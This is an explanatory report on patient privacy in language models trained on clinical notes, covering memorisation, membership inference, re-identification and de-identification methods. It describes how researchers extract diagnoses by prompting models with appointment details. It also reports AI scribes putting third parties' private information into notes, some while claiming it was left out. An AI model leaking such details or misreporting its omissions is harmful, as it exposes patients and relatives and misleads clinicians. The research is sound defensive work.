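# Patient privacy in AI models trained on clinical notes: risks and assurance

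## How patient notes enter an AI model and how they can get out

Hospitals, software companies and university researchers train language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on the notes that clinicians write about patients. They want programs that can draft a discharge letter, predict who will return to hospital or find a diagnosis in years of records. The notes hold some of the most private facts recorded about a person, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce them. Research on patient privacy in these models examines how large that risk is and what evidence a hospital or company can offer that a model does not expose the patients whose notes it was trained on.

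### What a medical record holds

An electronic health record is the digital file that health services keep on a patient. According to the US government's guide *Electronic Health Records*, it contains billing data, demographics, progress notes, vital signs, diagnoses, medications and test results. Some of this is stored in coded fields, where someone enters a number, such as a blood result, or picks a value from a fixed list, such as the code for pneumonia in ICD-10, an international catalogue of diagnoses. The rest is narrative clinical data, meaning free text and transcribed speech. Clinicians often have to enter the same diagnosis both ways, and Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) observe in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that when time is short, the coded version is often the incomplete one. In psychiatry, pathology and imaging, some findings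 exist only as text (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*), which is a large part of why researchers want the notes.

A discharge summary, which a hospital writes when a patient leaves, is a typical note. Under a draft US standard for exchanging health data, *USCDI Export for the Public*, it must give the dates and places of admission and discharge, the reasons for the stay and the instructions for afterwards. Here is an invented one:

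> Ellen Marsh, 61, came to Harbour General on 3 March 2026 with pneumonia and went home on 9 March. She drives the school bus in Little Wexcombe and lives with her brother, a former patient on this ward. She has had HIV since 2009, and her brother does not know. She will finish her antibiotics at home. Dr Osei will see her in clinic on 23 March.

The coded fields for this stay contain little more than an age, some dates and the codes for pneumonia and HIV. The bus, the brother and the secret appear only in the text. Marsh's name is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies one person by itself. Her age, village and job are quasi-identifiers, which identify her only in combination.

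A transcript of a consultation is even less filtered. Many clinics now use "ambient" tools that record the conversation, turn the speech into text and pass it to a language model, which drafts a note for the clinician to correct. Griot and colleagues cite a rollout to more than 7,000 physicians at the US health system Kaiser Permanente. The doctor who wrote Marsh's summary chose what to keep, but a transcript would include whatever the two of them said, perhaps including the brother's name and her reasons for not telling him.

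### Two routes into the weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers set during training. In next-word training, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives the model the beginning of a passage, and compares the model's prediction for the next token with the token that follows. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Continued pretraining repeats this procedure on a new body of text, starting with a model already trained this way on general text.

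Suppose Marsh's summary is in that new text. After "She drives the school", almost any model already predicts "bus", so the adjustment is tiny. After "Ellen Marsh, 61 ... HIV since", nothing in general English makes "2009" likely, so the model can improve its prediction only by storing something about this passage. One exposure may leave little trace. But clinicians routinely copy old notes into new ones, so the same sentence about her HIV may appear at every visit, and training usually makes several passes over the whole collection. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with openly available weights, for three passes over 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients in the United States, about fourteen notes per patient. They deliberately left the names in to measure what such a model can reveal,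 so their results may overstate the risk from notes that have had identifiers removed before training.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a particular task. Each example pairs an input with the desired output. Marsh's summary could become the question "Will this patient return within 30 days?", with the answer "no" if the hospital's later records show no readmission. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) produced 6,900 such questions from 702 patient stays. They cut each stay at a random moment, had a model write questions from the notes before the cut, and took the answers from the notes after it. Their training left the main model unchanged and stored the changes in an adapter, a small add-on file of weights. Anything the adapter retained about patients would therefore be in a file that is easy to copy and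 pass on.

A model can also be trained to write patient documents, not just answer yes or no. At Severance Hospital in Seoul, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, fine-tuned a model on 300 examples each of two document types, one of them the emergency department's discharge summary. Physicians wrote the example answers. Models trained only to answer questions about notes can also reveal patient information. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models to diagnose disease from hospital records and were able to extract patients' identifiers from the models.

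Developers often combine next-word training with fine-tuning. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a model pretrained from scratch on web text mixed with about 180 million notes from 11.7 million patients of NYU Langone Health in New York. After this next-word training alone, its predictions of readmission and four other outcomes were close to chance. Fine-tuning on notes with known outcomes made the predictions useful, so the same patients' notes could enter the model twice. Li and colleagues describe an older example, Me-LLaMA, which began as Meta's LLaMA 2 and went through continued pretraining on medical literature and on notes from MIMIC, a public collection of de-identified hospital records.

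Deleting Marsh's note from the hospital's database afterwards does not change any of these models. Their weights do not store the note as a separate file that an engineer could remove.

### Reading a record without learning it

With retrieval, the software instead fetches the relevant documents at the moment of use and places them before the question, and the model composes its answer from that text. At Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, Griot and colleagues built an assistant that collects a patient's age, allergies, medications and other coded data, adds up to 20 of the hospital's documents about the patient within a limit of 50,000 characters, and gives all of this to the model. The exchange doesn't change the model's weights, so a later question about another patient cannot draw Marsh's note out of them.

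With retrieval, the risk moves to the document store and to whoever can query it. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes automated attacks that copy such a store by asking a long series of questions, and weak access controls make these attacks easier. A model that uses retrieval may also have been trained on patient notes. The Severance system, for example, gives a patient's records to a model that the hospital had already fine-tuned on other patients' documents. An assurance that a product "only looks things up" therefore needs checking against how its developer made the model.

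### Four ways out

The most direct way Marsh's HIV status could get out is through theft of the training data. A thief who copies the hospital's files doesn't need the model. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such breaches are often an easier way to get patient information than attacking a model.

Before sharing notes with researchers, a hospital normally de-identifies them by removing or replacing listed identifiers such as names. Re-identification means working out whom a record in this deliberately shared dataset describes. Somebody who knows that the bus driver in a small village had pneumonia in March could search the notes for a bus driver with pneumonia and then read that the driver also has HIV. Ford and colleagues stress that such an intruder must already know something about the target and must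 work on one person at a time. They also distinguish re-identification from a failure to remove a single surname, which is usually not enough to identify anyone.

A trained model can disclose patient information to someone who has no access to the notes, because its output can reveal a fact about an identifiable patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a note-writing tool whose developer fine-tuned it on discharge summaries with names still in them. A doctor writing up one patient types "Follow up with cardiology", accepts the suggested ending, and puts another patient's name and a telephone number into the chart. This can happen without an attack because of memorisation, the capacity of a model to reproduce specific training content, word for word or in substance. A subtler form of disclosure is membership inference, which means determining whether a given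 person's record was in the training data. If a developer trained a model only on breast cancer patients' records, showing that a woman's record was in the training data would reveal her diagnosis.

The last way notes can get out is through what people type into the system. For example, a doctor pastes Marsh's summary into a shared assistant, which keeps it in temporary memory. If sessions are poorly separated, part of the summary can appear in a colleague's conversation about a different patient. Aroua and colleagues treat this as a fault in the application around the model, and the fix belongs there too.

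Hospitals can fight theft and leaks between sessions with the tools they use for any other software, such as encryption and strict separation of accounts. Those tools do little once a hospital chooses to share a dataset or deploy a model. Patients then depend on a claim that the data or the model will not expose them. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that HIPAA and the GDPR, the main US and EU laws on health privacy, offer limited guidance for testing that claim about a model, because legislators wrote them mainly to govern how data is handled.

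### Who might try

Whether an AI model is safe depends on who might attack it, what they already know and what access they have. A threat model is a statement of these assumptions, and Marsh's case needs at least three threat models.

A stranger may know easily found facts about a patient, such as her name, age, job and perhaps whether she has children. The stranger could type these into a model and ask for her medical history, or wait to see whether the model produces it unasked.

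A relative or a billing clerk knows more, even without having seen a note. Ronaghi and colleagues assume this attacker knows what an ordinary appointment reminder contains: the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit, doctor and practice. Marsh's brother could read all of it in a reminder left on the kitchen table. She is hiding her diagnosis from him, so he is a more plausible threat than a distant hacker. These details work well as a prompt because a clinic's notes often open with them, and a model trained on those notes will tend to continue from there. Ronaghi and colleagues also test an attacker who has a fragment of the latest note, as after a partial leak.

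Someone who holds the model's weights may know nothing about Marsh but has far better access than the stranger and the brother, who can only send prompts that the company running the model can log, slow down or block. With a downloaded copy, an attacker can make unlimited attempts, read the exact probability that the model gives to "HIV" after her name, and train the copy further so that it reveals more. Such copies do circulate. NYU Langone runs a consortium that distributes NYUTron, an earlier model trained on 7.25 million notes, although NYUTron scores risks from a note and does not write text. One attacker can also have both knowledge and access, such as a billing clerk with a downloaded model.

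### How to read the scores

Researchers report the success of such attacks, and of the defences against them, mostly through three numbers.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a method separates two groups. If an attack scores patients by how strongly the model's output points to a past abortion, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had an abortion scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Counting only outputs that mentioned abortion, Ronaghi and colleagues measured 0.51 when the attacker knew only public facts and 0.91 when the attacker had the appointment details. Because AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, an attack with a value near 0.5 can still be certain about a few patients while failing on most. Researchers studying membership inference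 therefore often report how many members an attack catches at a fixed rate of false alarms.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive claims that are true. In the same experiment, every output that attributed HIV to a patient based on appointment details was correct, a PPV of 1.00. The PPV was also 1.00 with public facts alone, where the AUROC was only 0.58, so a perfect PPV may reflect just a few lucky or cautious claims. PPV also depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a test group like this one, where about 45% had HIV, an attack that flags 80% of patients with HIV and wrongly flags 5% of the others would be right in 93% of its claims. In the full set of training notes, where about 1% of patients had HIV, the same attack on 10,000 patients would make 80 true claims and 495 false ones, a PPV of 14%. An attack that makes no false claims has a PPV of 1.00 however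 common the condition is, but the experiment included only about 110 patients without HIV. Even with no false claims about them, the true error rate could be nearly 3%, which would reduce the PPV to about 20% among the 10,000.

Recall is the share of true items a system finds. In an attack, it is the proportion of patients with a diagnosis whom the attack exposes; in de-identification, it is the proportion of identifiers the software catches. A reviewer might mark seven identifiers in Marsh's summary: her name, the doctor's, the hospital, the village and three dates. Software that finds six scores 0.86, whether it missed "9 March" or "Ellen Marsh". Ford and colleagues note that evaluators may count either missed identifiers or documents with at least one miss. With 1,000 notes of ten identifiers each, a recall of 0.98 leaves 200 identifiers behind, which could be spread across 200 notes or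 concentrated in 20.

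## Identifying details in discharge notes and oncology records

Software can find a name in a note and delete it. The other details that point to a patient are harder to list in advance, because much depends on who is reading. Suppose Ellen Marsh's hospital also wrote a fuller account of her stay, and software has already removed her name, her village, the hospitals and the dates:

> This 61-year-old became breathless while driving on the morning of the flood, and a parent from the school run brought her in. Her brother gave the history because she could not finish a sentence. She spent two nights in intensive care at the regional centre before returning to this ward. She lives above the old post office. Her brother had pneumonia here in January.

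### Clues that outlast the name

The story of how an illness began is often the most distinctive part of a discharge note. Here the software removed the date, but a stranger could find it by looking up the flood in the local news. The parent who drove Marsh to the hospital and the families of the children on the bus could recognise her from the first sentence, then read the rest of the note.

Her movements between hospitals also make her easier to identify. Few patients in any week go from a local ward to intensive care elsewhere and return two nights later, and the staff who arranged the transfer may remember it. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (Casey, Dunbar and colleagues, 2025), a study of Scottish records, describes templates that automatically insert the hospital, the ward and the clinician's details into notes. Some wards are named after a doctor or a local place, and the study's annotators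 disagreed about how to classify those names. They also disagreed about whether an occupation matters in a phrase like "the police found the patient". Unlike Marsh's job, the occupation in that phrase doesn't describe the patient.

A home described as "above the old post office" is almost as identifying as an address for anyone who lives nearby. Her brother, who supplied the history, is identifiable too, and the note reveals that he also had pneumonia. Mentioning both siblings makes each easier to find, because very few wards will have treated a brother and sister for pneumonia in the same winter.

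*Beyond De-Identification* (2025) sorts such clues into nine categories of indirect identifiers (also called quasi-identifiers). The researchers applied the scheme to 100 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the de-identified MIMIC collection. They designed the categories with acquaintances, relatives and medical staff in mind as possible intruders. Different readers could identify a patient from different clues. In Marsh's case, a nurse might recognise the transfer and a neighbour the post office.

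### A year of discharge summaries in Edinburgh

Researchers have rarely studied how often these clues occur in real notes. The main attempt comes from DataLoch, a service based at the University of Edinburgh that gives approved researchers controlled access to health records. Its team used about 89,000 discharge summaries written in 2022 at three major hospitals in NHS Lothian, the health board for Edinburgh and its surroundings. The summaries covered adults who had stayed more than 24 hours.

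Nobody could read that many documents closely, so the team split them into sentences. A program then grouped sentences of similar meaning and labelled each group with its most characteristic words, such as "ambulance, call, remember, police". Staff picked out the groups that might contain private details, read the summaries those sentences came from, and discussed the results with clinicians and data protection officials.

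Casey and colleagues sorted what they found into six categories: unusual diseases or events, social circumstances, locations and organisations, mental health, police involvement, and crime. A project poster, *Understanding privacy risk in electronic health records* (2023), gives examples, including a wood-chipper accident, a fall into a concrete pit at work, the loss of a particular finger, a named Edinburgh café and a small Scottish island. A colleague or a local reporter could connect several of these details to one person, even though none is a patient's name or record number.

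Risk varied with age and with how often a patient came in. The team was most concerned about rare and unique events among younger patients, probably because fewer young adults stay in hospital overnight and more of them arrive after an accident or self-harm. When one kind of clue appeared, Casey and colleagues often found a series of others in later reports. As Ford and colleagues point out, a divorce or the ages of someone's children would not identify a patient alone. But three linked summaries that mention the divorce, the children's ages and a fall at a named workplace might together describe only one person.

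The team also asked the public what notes for research should contain. DARE UK's *Final Public Involvement and Engagement report* (2023) covers two workshops with 39 people and a survey of 1,030 adults in Scotland. Participants thought descriptions of unusual tattoos could almost always be removed. They were less sure about children's ages, and one option was to give a range.

The DataLoch study shows what kinds of clues to look for, but it did not estimate how many patients someone could identify. Its method may also have missed some of the most revealing details, because it groups similar sentences, and an event that appears once in 89,000 summaries may not belong to any group.

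### Copy-forward

Clinicians fill records with repeated text by pasting old notes into new ones, a practice known as copy-forward. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes containing 33 billion words and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. Roughly half of the duplicated text came from the author's own notes and the rest from someone else's.

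The amount of repeated text depends on the kind of note and on how researchers count. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) reports that admission notes by trainee doctors in the MIMIC data were 97 to 98% redundant, compared with 0.12% for one type of nursing report. *CARE* (2026), which tests a safety check for AI-written summaries, looked only for repeats within a single hospital stay. It found that about a fifth of sentences were near-copies of earlier ones, and that 484 of 500 stays had at least one near-copy.

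Suppose Marsh's six nights produced an admission note, six daily notes and a discharge summary, each containing the pasted line "drives the school bus, lives with brother". A developer who makes three passes over the data would show the model that line 24 times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Copying also gives de-identification software more chances to fail. If the software catches an identifier 98% of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 15% chance that at least one of eight copies survives. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because software that misses a phrase once will tend to miss every identical copy.

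The repetition is uneven across patients. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) measured duplication in text that a language model had produced from patient records. The longest and most complex records generated the most items, so a model trained on the raw collection would give those patients extra weight. If ordinary notes follow the same pattern, the patients the DataLoch team worried about, those with many admissions and eventful histories, are also the ones whose details appear most often in the training data. Staff who review records one at a time will not notice the duplication, because it is visible only across the whole collection.

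Some of the repeated text is harmless. When Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their model with appointment details, 36% of the output tokens that matched the patient's notes were template wording of the kind found in thousands of charts. Developers can also remove duplicates before training, although this can delete most of the text. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023) reports that deleting sentences repeated within and between notes cut the median MIMIC-III note from 139 words to 10. This need not harm the model, since removing duplicates improved results on two outside tests in the study of machine-generated text. However, it would still leave one copy of identifying details such as the line about the bus.

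### Cancer records

Oncology notes contain all of these clues and others, such as a diagnosis that may itself be rare. SEER, the US government's cancer registry programme, records about five new cases of uveal melanoma, a cancer inside the eye, per million people each year. In the table's example, a hospital serves two million people, and a de-identified note describes a man in his fifties or sixties who began treatment for uveal melanoma in March. Slightly more than half of patients with this cancer are men. The table is based on the assumptions that half of those men are aged 50 to 69 and that treatment starts are spread evenly over the year.

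| Detail in the note | Patients expected per year |
|---|---|
| Uveal melanoma, catchment of two million | 10 |
| Male | 6 |
| Aged 50 to 69 | 3 |
| Began treatment in March | 0.25 |

The note shows that at least one such man exists, so the last figure is the expected number of other men who fit the description. If cases arise independently, there is about a 78% chance that there are no others and a 19% chance that there is exactly one, so the chance that the description fits only one or two men is about 97%. A stranger can't work out his name from the rarity of the description alone, but a colleague who knows that he had treatment for an eye tumour that spring can be fairly sure the note is his, and can then read the rest of it.

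Identifying a patient with a common cancer takes more detail, and treatment dates often provide it. SEER records roughly 130 new breast cancers a year per 100,000 women, or about 1,300 in the same catchment. If half the patients are aged 50 to 69 and surgeons operate on 250 days a year, between two and three women in that age band have surgery on any given day. If radiotherapy can then begin on any of 30 working days in the following weeks, the expected number of other women with the same pair of dates is about 0.09, and more than nine in ten women would have a pair that no one else shares. Moving every date by the same number of days hides the actual dates but preserves the gaps between treatments. About 20 other women would share a patient's gap between surgery and radiotherapy. If the record contained a second gap that varied as much, no other woman would match both gaps about half the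 time, and with a third gap there would almost never be another match.

Patients with rare tumours often travel to a specialist centre. A centre that serves 15 million people would treat perhaps two men who fit the description above each March, so the patient is slightly harder to identify than he was at the smaller hospital. But the name of an eye cancer unit also reveals the type of illness, and if the note adds a home district with 1% of the population the centre serves, he is almost certainly the only match. Children's cancers are rare enough for this to matter in most notes. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, a study of children's cancer notes in Houston, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) warn that a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a child. They also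 warn that de-identification software often misses local abbreviations for the facility.

A brief mention of a clinical trial can also help identify a patient. A trial's registration number leads to a public web page that usually lists the participating hospitals, the entry criteria and the number of participants. If a trial enrolled 40 people at ten hospitals, a note that gives the registration number and the hospital narrows the patient to about four people on average. The entry criteria may also reveal facts that the note omits, such as a tumour mutation or the failure of an earlier drug.

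Genetic findings in a patient's notes can also reveal medical information about relatives. Some people with uveal melanoma carry an inherited harmful variant in the BAP1 gene, which raises the risk of several cancers. Each of a carrier's children has a one in two chance of inheriting the variant, and each sibling usually has the same chance of carrying it. A sentence such as "sister tested positive at 38" records the sister's test result in the patient's file. Anyone who identifies the patient also learns the sister's result, and she may not know that the file exists.

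### Recorded consultations and AI scribes

An oncologist taking a family history by hand writes down the sister's test result but not the details of her divorce. AI scribes, also called ambient tools, record both, and the draft note may include either. A UK review reported by Medical Economics (2026) found that AI scribes write longer notes than clinicians do, which leaves more text to check.

Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, tested the drafting step. They took ten transcripts of mostly role-played consultations and had a language model add private information about someone the patient knew. They used six relationships (child, parent, sibling or cousin, partner, friend, and someone from work or school) and seven topics, ranging from stigmatising illness to political views, which gave 420 transcripts. None of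 the added information was relevant to the patient's care, so a good note would leave it all out.

Six models available in late 2024 then wrote notes from the transcripts. When the prompt only asked for a clinical note, 7% to 36% of notes included the other person's information, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to include only information relevant to the patient's care reduced the range to 2–33%. The worst notes gave the person's name or relationship to the patient, as in a line about a friend called Lydia and her mental health. Health and lifestyle information leaked most, perhaps because it resembles what belongs in a note, and information about sexuality leaked least.

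When the researchers asked the models directly whether a clinician should share such information in the record, the lowest score was 83%, and one model was right every time. But answering correctly did not ensure that a model followed the rule while writing. A few notes disclosed a colleague's mental health problems by stating that they had been left out as irrelevant.

The researchers got better results when they had the model write a note and then told it to edit the note to include only information relevant to the patient's care. Leaks fell to between 2% and 6% of notes, and almost none of the leaks were specific. An instruction simply to "preserve privacy" left leaks in 12% to 33% of notes, partly because models replaced "his mother" with "a family member" and kept the rest. However, the notes edited for relevance contained 5 to 15 percentage points fewer of the facts in the reference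 notes than the original drafts did.

An automatic method flagged the leaks. In a check by one human annotator, 86% of flagged leaks were real, and the researchers estimated that the method caught 84% of all leaks. The false alarms and missed leaks roughly cancel out, so the overall rates are probably about right for this test. It is less certain how well they carry over to a clinic, because the conversations were tidier than real ones, all 420 transcripts came from ten consultations, and models have improved considerably since 2024. Chim and colleagues also tested the models without the safeguards and clinician review that surround a commercial product.

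Oncology would be a harder test because the instruction that worked best relies on a clear division between what is relevant to the patient and what is not. The study built its transcripts to have that division, but in a cancer clinic a sister's ovarian tumour, her age at diagnosis and her genetic test are relevant. A scribe that followed the instruction perfectly would still record them. The risk also depends on which text a developer keeps for training, because the finished notes contain only the private details that the scribe included, while the transcripts contain all of them.

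### Coded data can be unique too

This seems to support a common view among those who control health data that free text is riskier than coded fields. Ford and colleagues give part of the reason. Details such as living on the fourteenth floor of a block with a broken lift, or leaving prison on a particular date, are more likely to appear in free text, since coded fields often have no place for them.

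Coded data can identify people even without a written narrative. Every detail in the uveal melanoma table (diagnosis, sex, age band, hospital and month) would normally be in coded fields, as would the dates of a woman's surgery and radiotherapy. Palacios and colleagues cite research showing that diagnosis codes alone can breach a patient's privacy and that the set of hospitals a person visits can identify them. They also cite a study that used news reports to find 35 of 81 named patients in Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses.

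Which kind of data is riskier depends on the intruder. Coded fields are riskier when the intruder has a large outside dataset, such as an electoral register, because a computer can match the columns for thousands of people at once. Marsh's neighbour has no such dataset but knows about the flood, so the text reveals far more to them. Text used to offer some protection against large-scale matching because someone had to read it first. That protection is weaker now that language models can extract ages, jobs and places from notes into columns, and this extraction is much of the reason researchers want the notes.

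If a hospital shares notes alongside the coded fields, the text can only add to the risk, by an amount that is hard to measure. Before releasing a table, staff can count how many patients share each combination of age band, diagnosis and month. Ford and colleagues argue that no equivalent calculation exists for free text, because the number of identifying facts varies between documents and nobody can tell what they are until a person or a program has read the text.

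## Psychiatric notes and therapy transcripts

In most hospital notes, the details that identify a patient are incidental to the medical content. Software could delete the school bus and the old post office from Ellen Marsh's record, and a researcher studying pneumonia would lose nothing. In psychiatry and psychotherapy, the patient's life story is much of the clinical content. A psychiatrist reaches a diagnosis partly from what happened to a patient, in what order, and how the patient understood it, so deleting those events would remove much of what makes the note useful.

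### Three records of one session

Suppose Marsh starts seeing a psychologist to decide whether to tell her brother about her HIV. One session can leave three kinds of record. The progress note goes into her medical record, where other clinicians can read it:

> Session 4. Mood low, sleeping better. Discussed telling a relative about a medical condition. Continue weekly sessions and sertraline 50 mg.

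The psychologist may also keep private notes, often called process notes, as reminders for the next session:

> More afraid of Colin's contempt than of the illness. Talks about him the way she talks about their father. Ask about the father.

If the session took place on a messaging platform, or if a program recorded and transcribed it, there is also a complete log of what both people said. Marsh's side of it might include this:

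> I got it from Neil at the depot. His wife still doesn't know, and he's told me what will happen if I talk.

Almost nobody could identify Marsh from the progress note, but anyone at the bus depot could identify her from the log, which also reveals Neil's infection, his affair and his threat. Neil, his wife, Marsh's brother and their father appear somewhere in these records without having agreed to it.

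Session recordings also contain the patient's voice. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025) warn in their survey, *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models*, that an attacker can rebuild speech from some of the acoustic measurements that diagnostic models use. Sharing the measurements instead of the audio therefore does not make the patient anonymous.

### What exposure has cost patients

There is little evidence of harm from exposure of most health data. Ford and colleagues cite a US study that found no case of re-identification or harm to a patient among more than 90 million health records leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021. Some harm may go unreported, since a person who complains about an exposed secret has to repeat it. But there is one large and well-documented case of harm involving psychotherapy data.

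A hacker stole the patient records of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. In 2020 the hacker demanded a ransom from the company, published some of the records online, and then asked individual patients for money to keep their notes private. According to ponder's *He called himself an ‘untouchable hacker god’*, the crime affected 33,000 people. The stolen files linked the notes to names and contact details, so the hacker did not need to re-identify anyone.

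In July 2026 Finland's Supreme Court refused leave to appeal to Aleksanteri Kivimäki, the man convicted in the Vastaamo case, so his prison sentence stands. The Finnish newspaper Kaleva reported that police were looking for him at the time (*Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu*, 2026). Finland's Insurance Court has set compensation for victims' suffering at 1,000 to 2,000 euros, depending on how sensitive the therapy data were, and so treated the content of the notes as part of the injury (Piiroinen, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*, 2026).

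The Vastaamo breach was a theft from a database and involved no AI model. It is evidence of how much harm follows when someone links therapy notes to names, but not of how often a model would make that link. A model trained on such notes could make that link by producing a psychiatric diagnosis when prompted with a patient's details, or by revealing that a person's record was in a therapy dataset.

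Fear of exposure can also do damage by itself. Ford and colleagues report that some members of the public worry that patients who doubt the security of their data will tell clinicians less. That would be a problem in any clinic, but especially in psychotherapy, which depends almost entirely on what the client is willing to say.

### The US protection for "psychotherapy notes"

HIPAA's Privacy Rule protects one kind of mental health record more strongly than the rest. A clinic can use ordinary protected health information (PHI), which is health information that can be tied to an individual, for treatment, payment or "health care operations" without the patient's permission. *§ 164.501 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), includes creating de-identified data among those operations. A clinic can therefore remove the identifiers from Marsh's progress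 notes without asking her, and the rule then does not limit training a model on the result.

Almost any use of psychotherapy notes requires the patient's written authorisation. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the exceptions in *§ 164.508 Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020). The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment. The clinic may use them in its own training programmes and to defend itself if the patient sues. The few other exceptions include oversight of the therapist and disclosures that another law requires.

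"Training" in this list means teaching students and practitioners to counsel people under supervision, not training a model. Creating de-identified data is not on the list either. On a plain reading, a clinic would need Marsh's authorisation even to remove the names from her psychotherapy notes for use in a training set. The form would have to specify the information, the recipients, the purpose and an expiry date or event. The clinic could combine it only with another authorisation for psychotherapy notes. If Marsh declined to sign, the clinic could not refuse to treat her, except where the treatment was research-related.

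The definition covers notes that a mental health professional recorded, "in any medium", while "documenting or analyzing the contents of conversation" in a private, group, joint or family counselling session. The notes must also be "separated from the rest of the individual's medical record". The definition excludes prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of matters such as diagnosis, symptoms and progress. It therefore covers the psychologist's reminder about Marsh's father but not her progress note.

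The definition does not mention transcripts or message logs. When the US health department, HHS, published the rule in December 2000, it explained that the therapist must create and keep the notes for their own use, and that notes routinely shared with others do not qualify. The notes also cannot be the only source of information critical for treatment or payment. The table applies these conditions to three records of a session.

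| Condition | Therapist's private notes | Recording a therapist makes for later review | Platform's message log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by a mental health professional | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the client typed half of it |
| Documents a counselling conversation | Yes | Yes | Arguably, since it is the conversation |
| Separate from the medical record | Yes | If the therapist stores it separately | Depends on the platform's filing |
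| Kept for the therapist's own use | Yes | Yes | No, since the client and the company can use it |
| Not the only source of critical information | Usually | Usually | Doubtful if the other notes are brief |
| Likely result | Protected | Probably protected | Probably not protected |

A complete message log of a therapy session probably has weaker protection than a psychologist's brief private notes, because HHS did not base the special protection for psychotherapy notes on sensitivity alone. Commenters asked HHS to cover other sensitive records, such as those about HIV and sexual problems. HHS declined, reasoning that psychotherapy notes are the therapist's personal notes and of little use to anyone else. A message log is useful to several parties, including a company that wants to train a model. A client's lawyer could still argue that the phrase "in any medium" leaves room for new kinds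 of record, and that a complete log contains everything the protection was meant to keep private.

A log is still PHI, because HHS confirmed the rule covers transcribed and oral information. The special protection doesn't carry over when information is copied from one document to another. If an AI scribe copied the psychologist's remark about Marsh's father into the progress note, the copy would have only the ordinary protection.

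### Removing the names, or rewriting the story

*De-identification of psychiatric intake records* (Stubbs, Filannino and Uzuner, 2017) describes a 2016 contest that tested how well software could de-identify psychiatric records. The organisers supplied 1,000 intake records, which clinicians write when they first assess a patient. Nine teams ran existing software on 600 of the records without adapting it, and the best F1 score was 0.799. F1 combines recall, the share of identifiers that the software finds, with precision, the share of flagged items that are identifiers. If the two were equal, the best system would have missed about one identifier in five.

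In another part of the contest, 15 teams had two months to train their systems on psychiatric records in which people had marked the identifiers. The best F1 rose to 0.914, equivalent to missing about one in twelve identifiers. That was slightly below the best result in a similar 2014 contest on other medical records, which suggests that psychiatric text is harder to de-identify. A hospital that buys software trained elsewhere should expect a score closer to the unadapted result. Newer systems may do better, but even a perfect one would remove only the listed identifiers and leave the patient's story in the text.

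South London and Maudsley, an NHS mental health trust that serves about 1.3 million people, has let approved researchers search its de-identified notes since about 2008 through a register called CRIS. Unlike the contest systems, its software takes the patient's name from the trust's own database and looks for it in that patient's notes. Ford and colleagues, some of them affiliated with the trust, report a precision and recall of 98%. The method works best on details the trust already holds, so it should catch "Marsh" but may not recognise Neil, whose name isn't in any database field.

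This approach removes little of the clinical content, so it also leaves in the identifying events. The trust relies on access controls to limit the risk. A patient-led committee reviews each research application, and anyone who wants to use the text to develop software must justify the amount and kind of text they need.

Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, instead change the story and try to keep its clinical structure. Their system first uses a language model to turn a case history into a graph that links symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and past illnesses by their relationships, such as which drug treated which condition. Dates become the number of days before or after the assessment. The model also splits the context of each symptom into a situation, a thought, an emotion and a behaviour.

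The system then changes the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and occupation in the graph, within limits set by the diagnosis, and replaces test results with others that have the same clinical meaning. A language model invents new circumstances for each symptom, working backwards from the most recent. Finally, the model writes a new narrative from the altered graph. Marsh's fear of a colleague at the depot might become a shop manager's fear of a former tenant, with the same anxiety, timing and treatment.

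Lim and Kim tested Anonpsy on 90 case histories from a published psychiatric textbook. For ten of them, five psychiatrists read the original and then two rewrites, one by Anonpsy and one by the same language model using a careful prompt but no graph. They rated the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link the text to a person. Anonpsy averaged 1.54 and the prompt-only rewrite 2.80. In 41 of 50 comparisons, the psychiatrists found the prompt-only rewrite closer to the original.

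No Anonpsy narrative scored above 3. In one case two psychiatrists gave a 3 because the rewrite kept a rare diagnosis, Lyme disease. The ratings are expert opinions, and the psychiatrists knew only what was in the textbook. A relative would know other things about the patient and might recognise a pattern of illness that a stranger would not.

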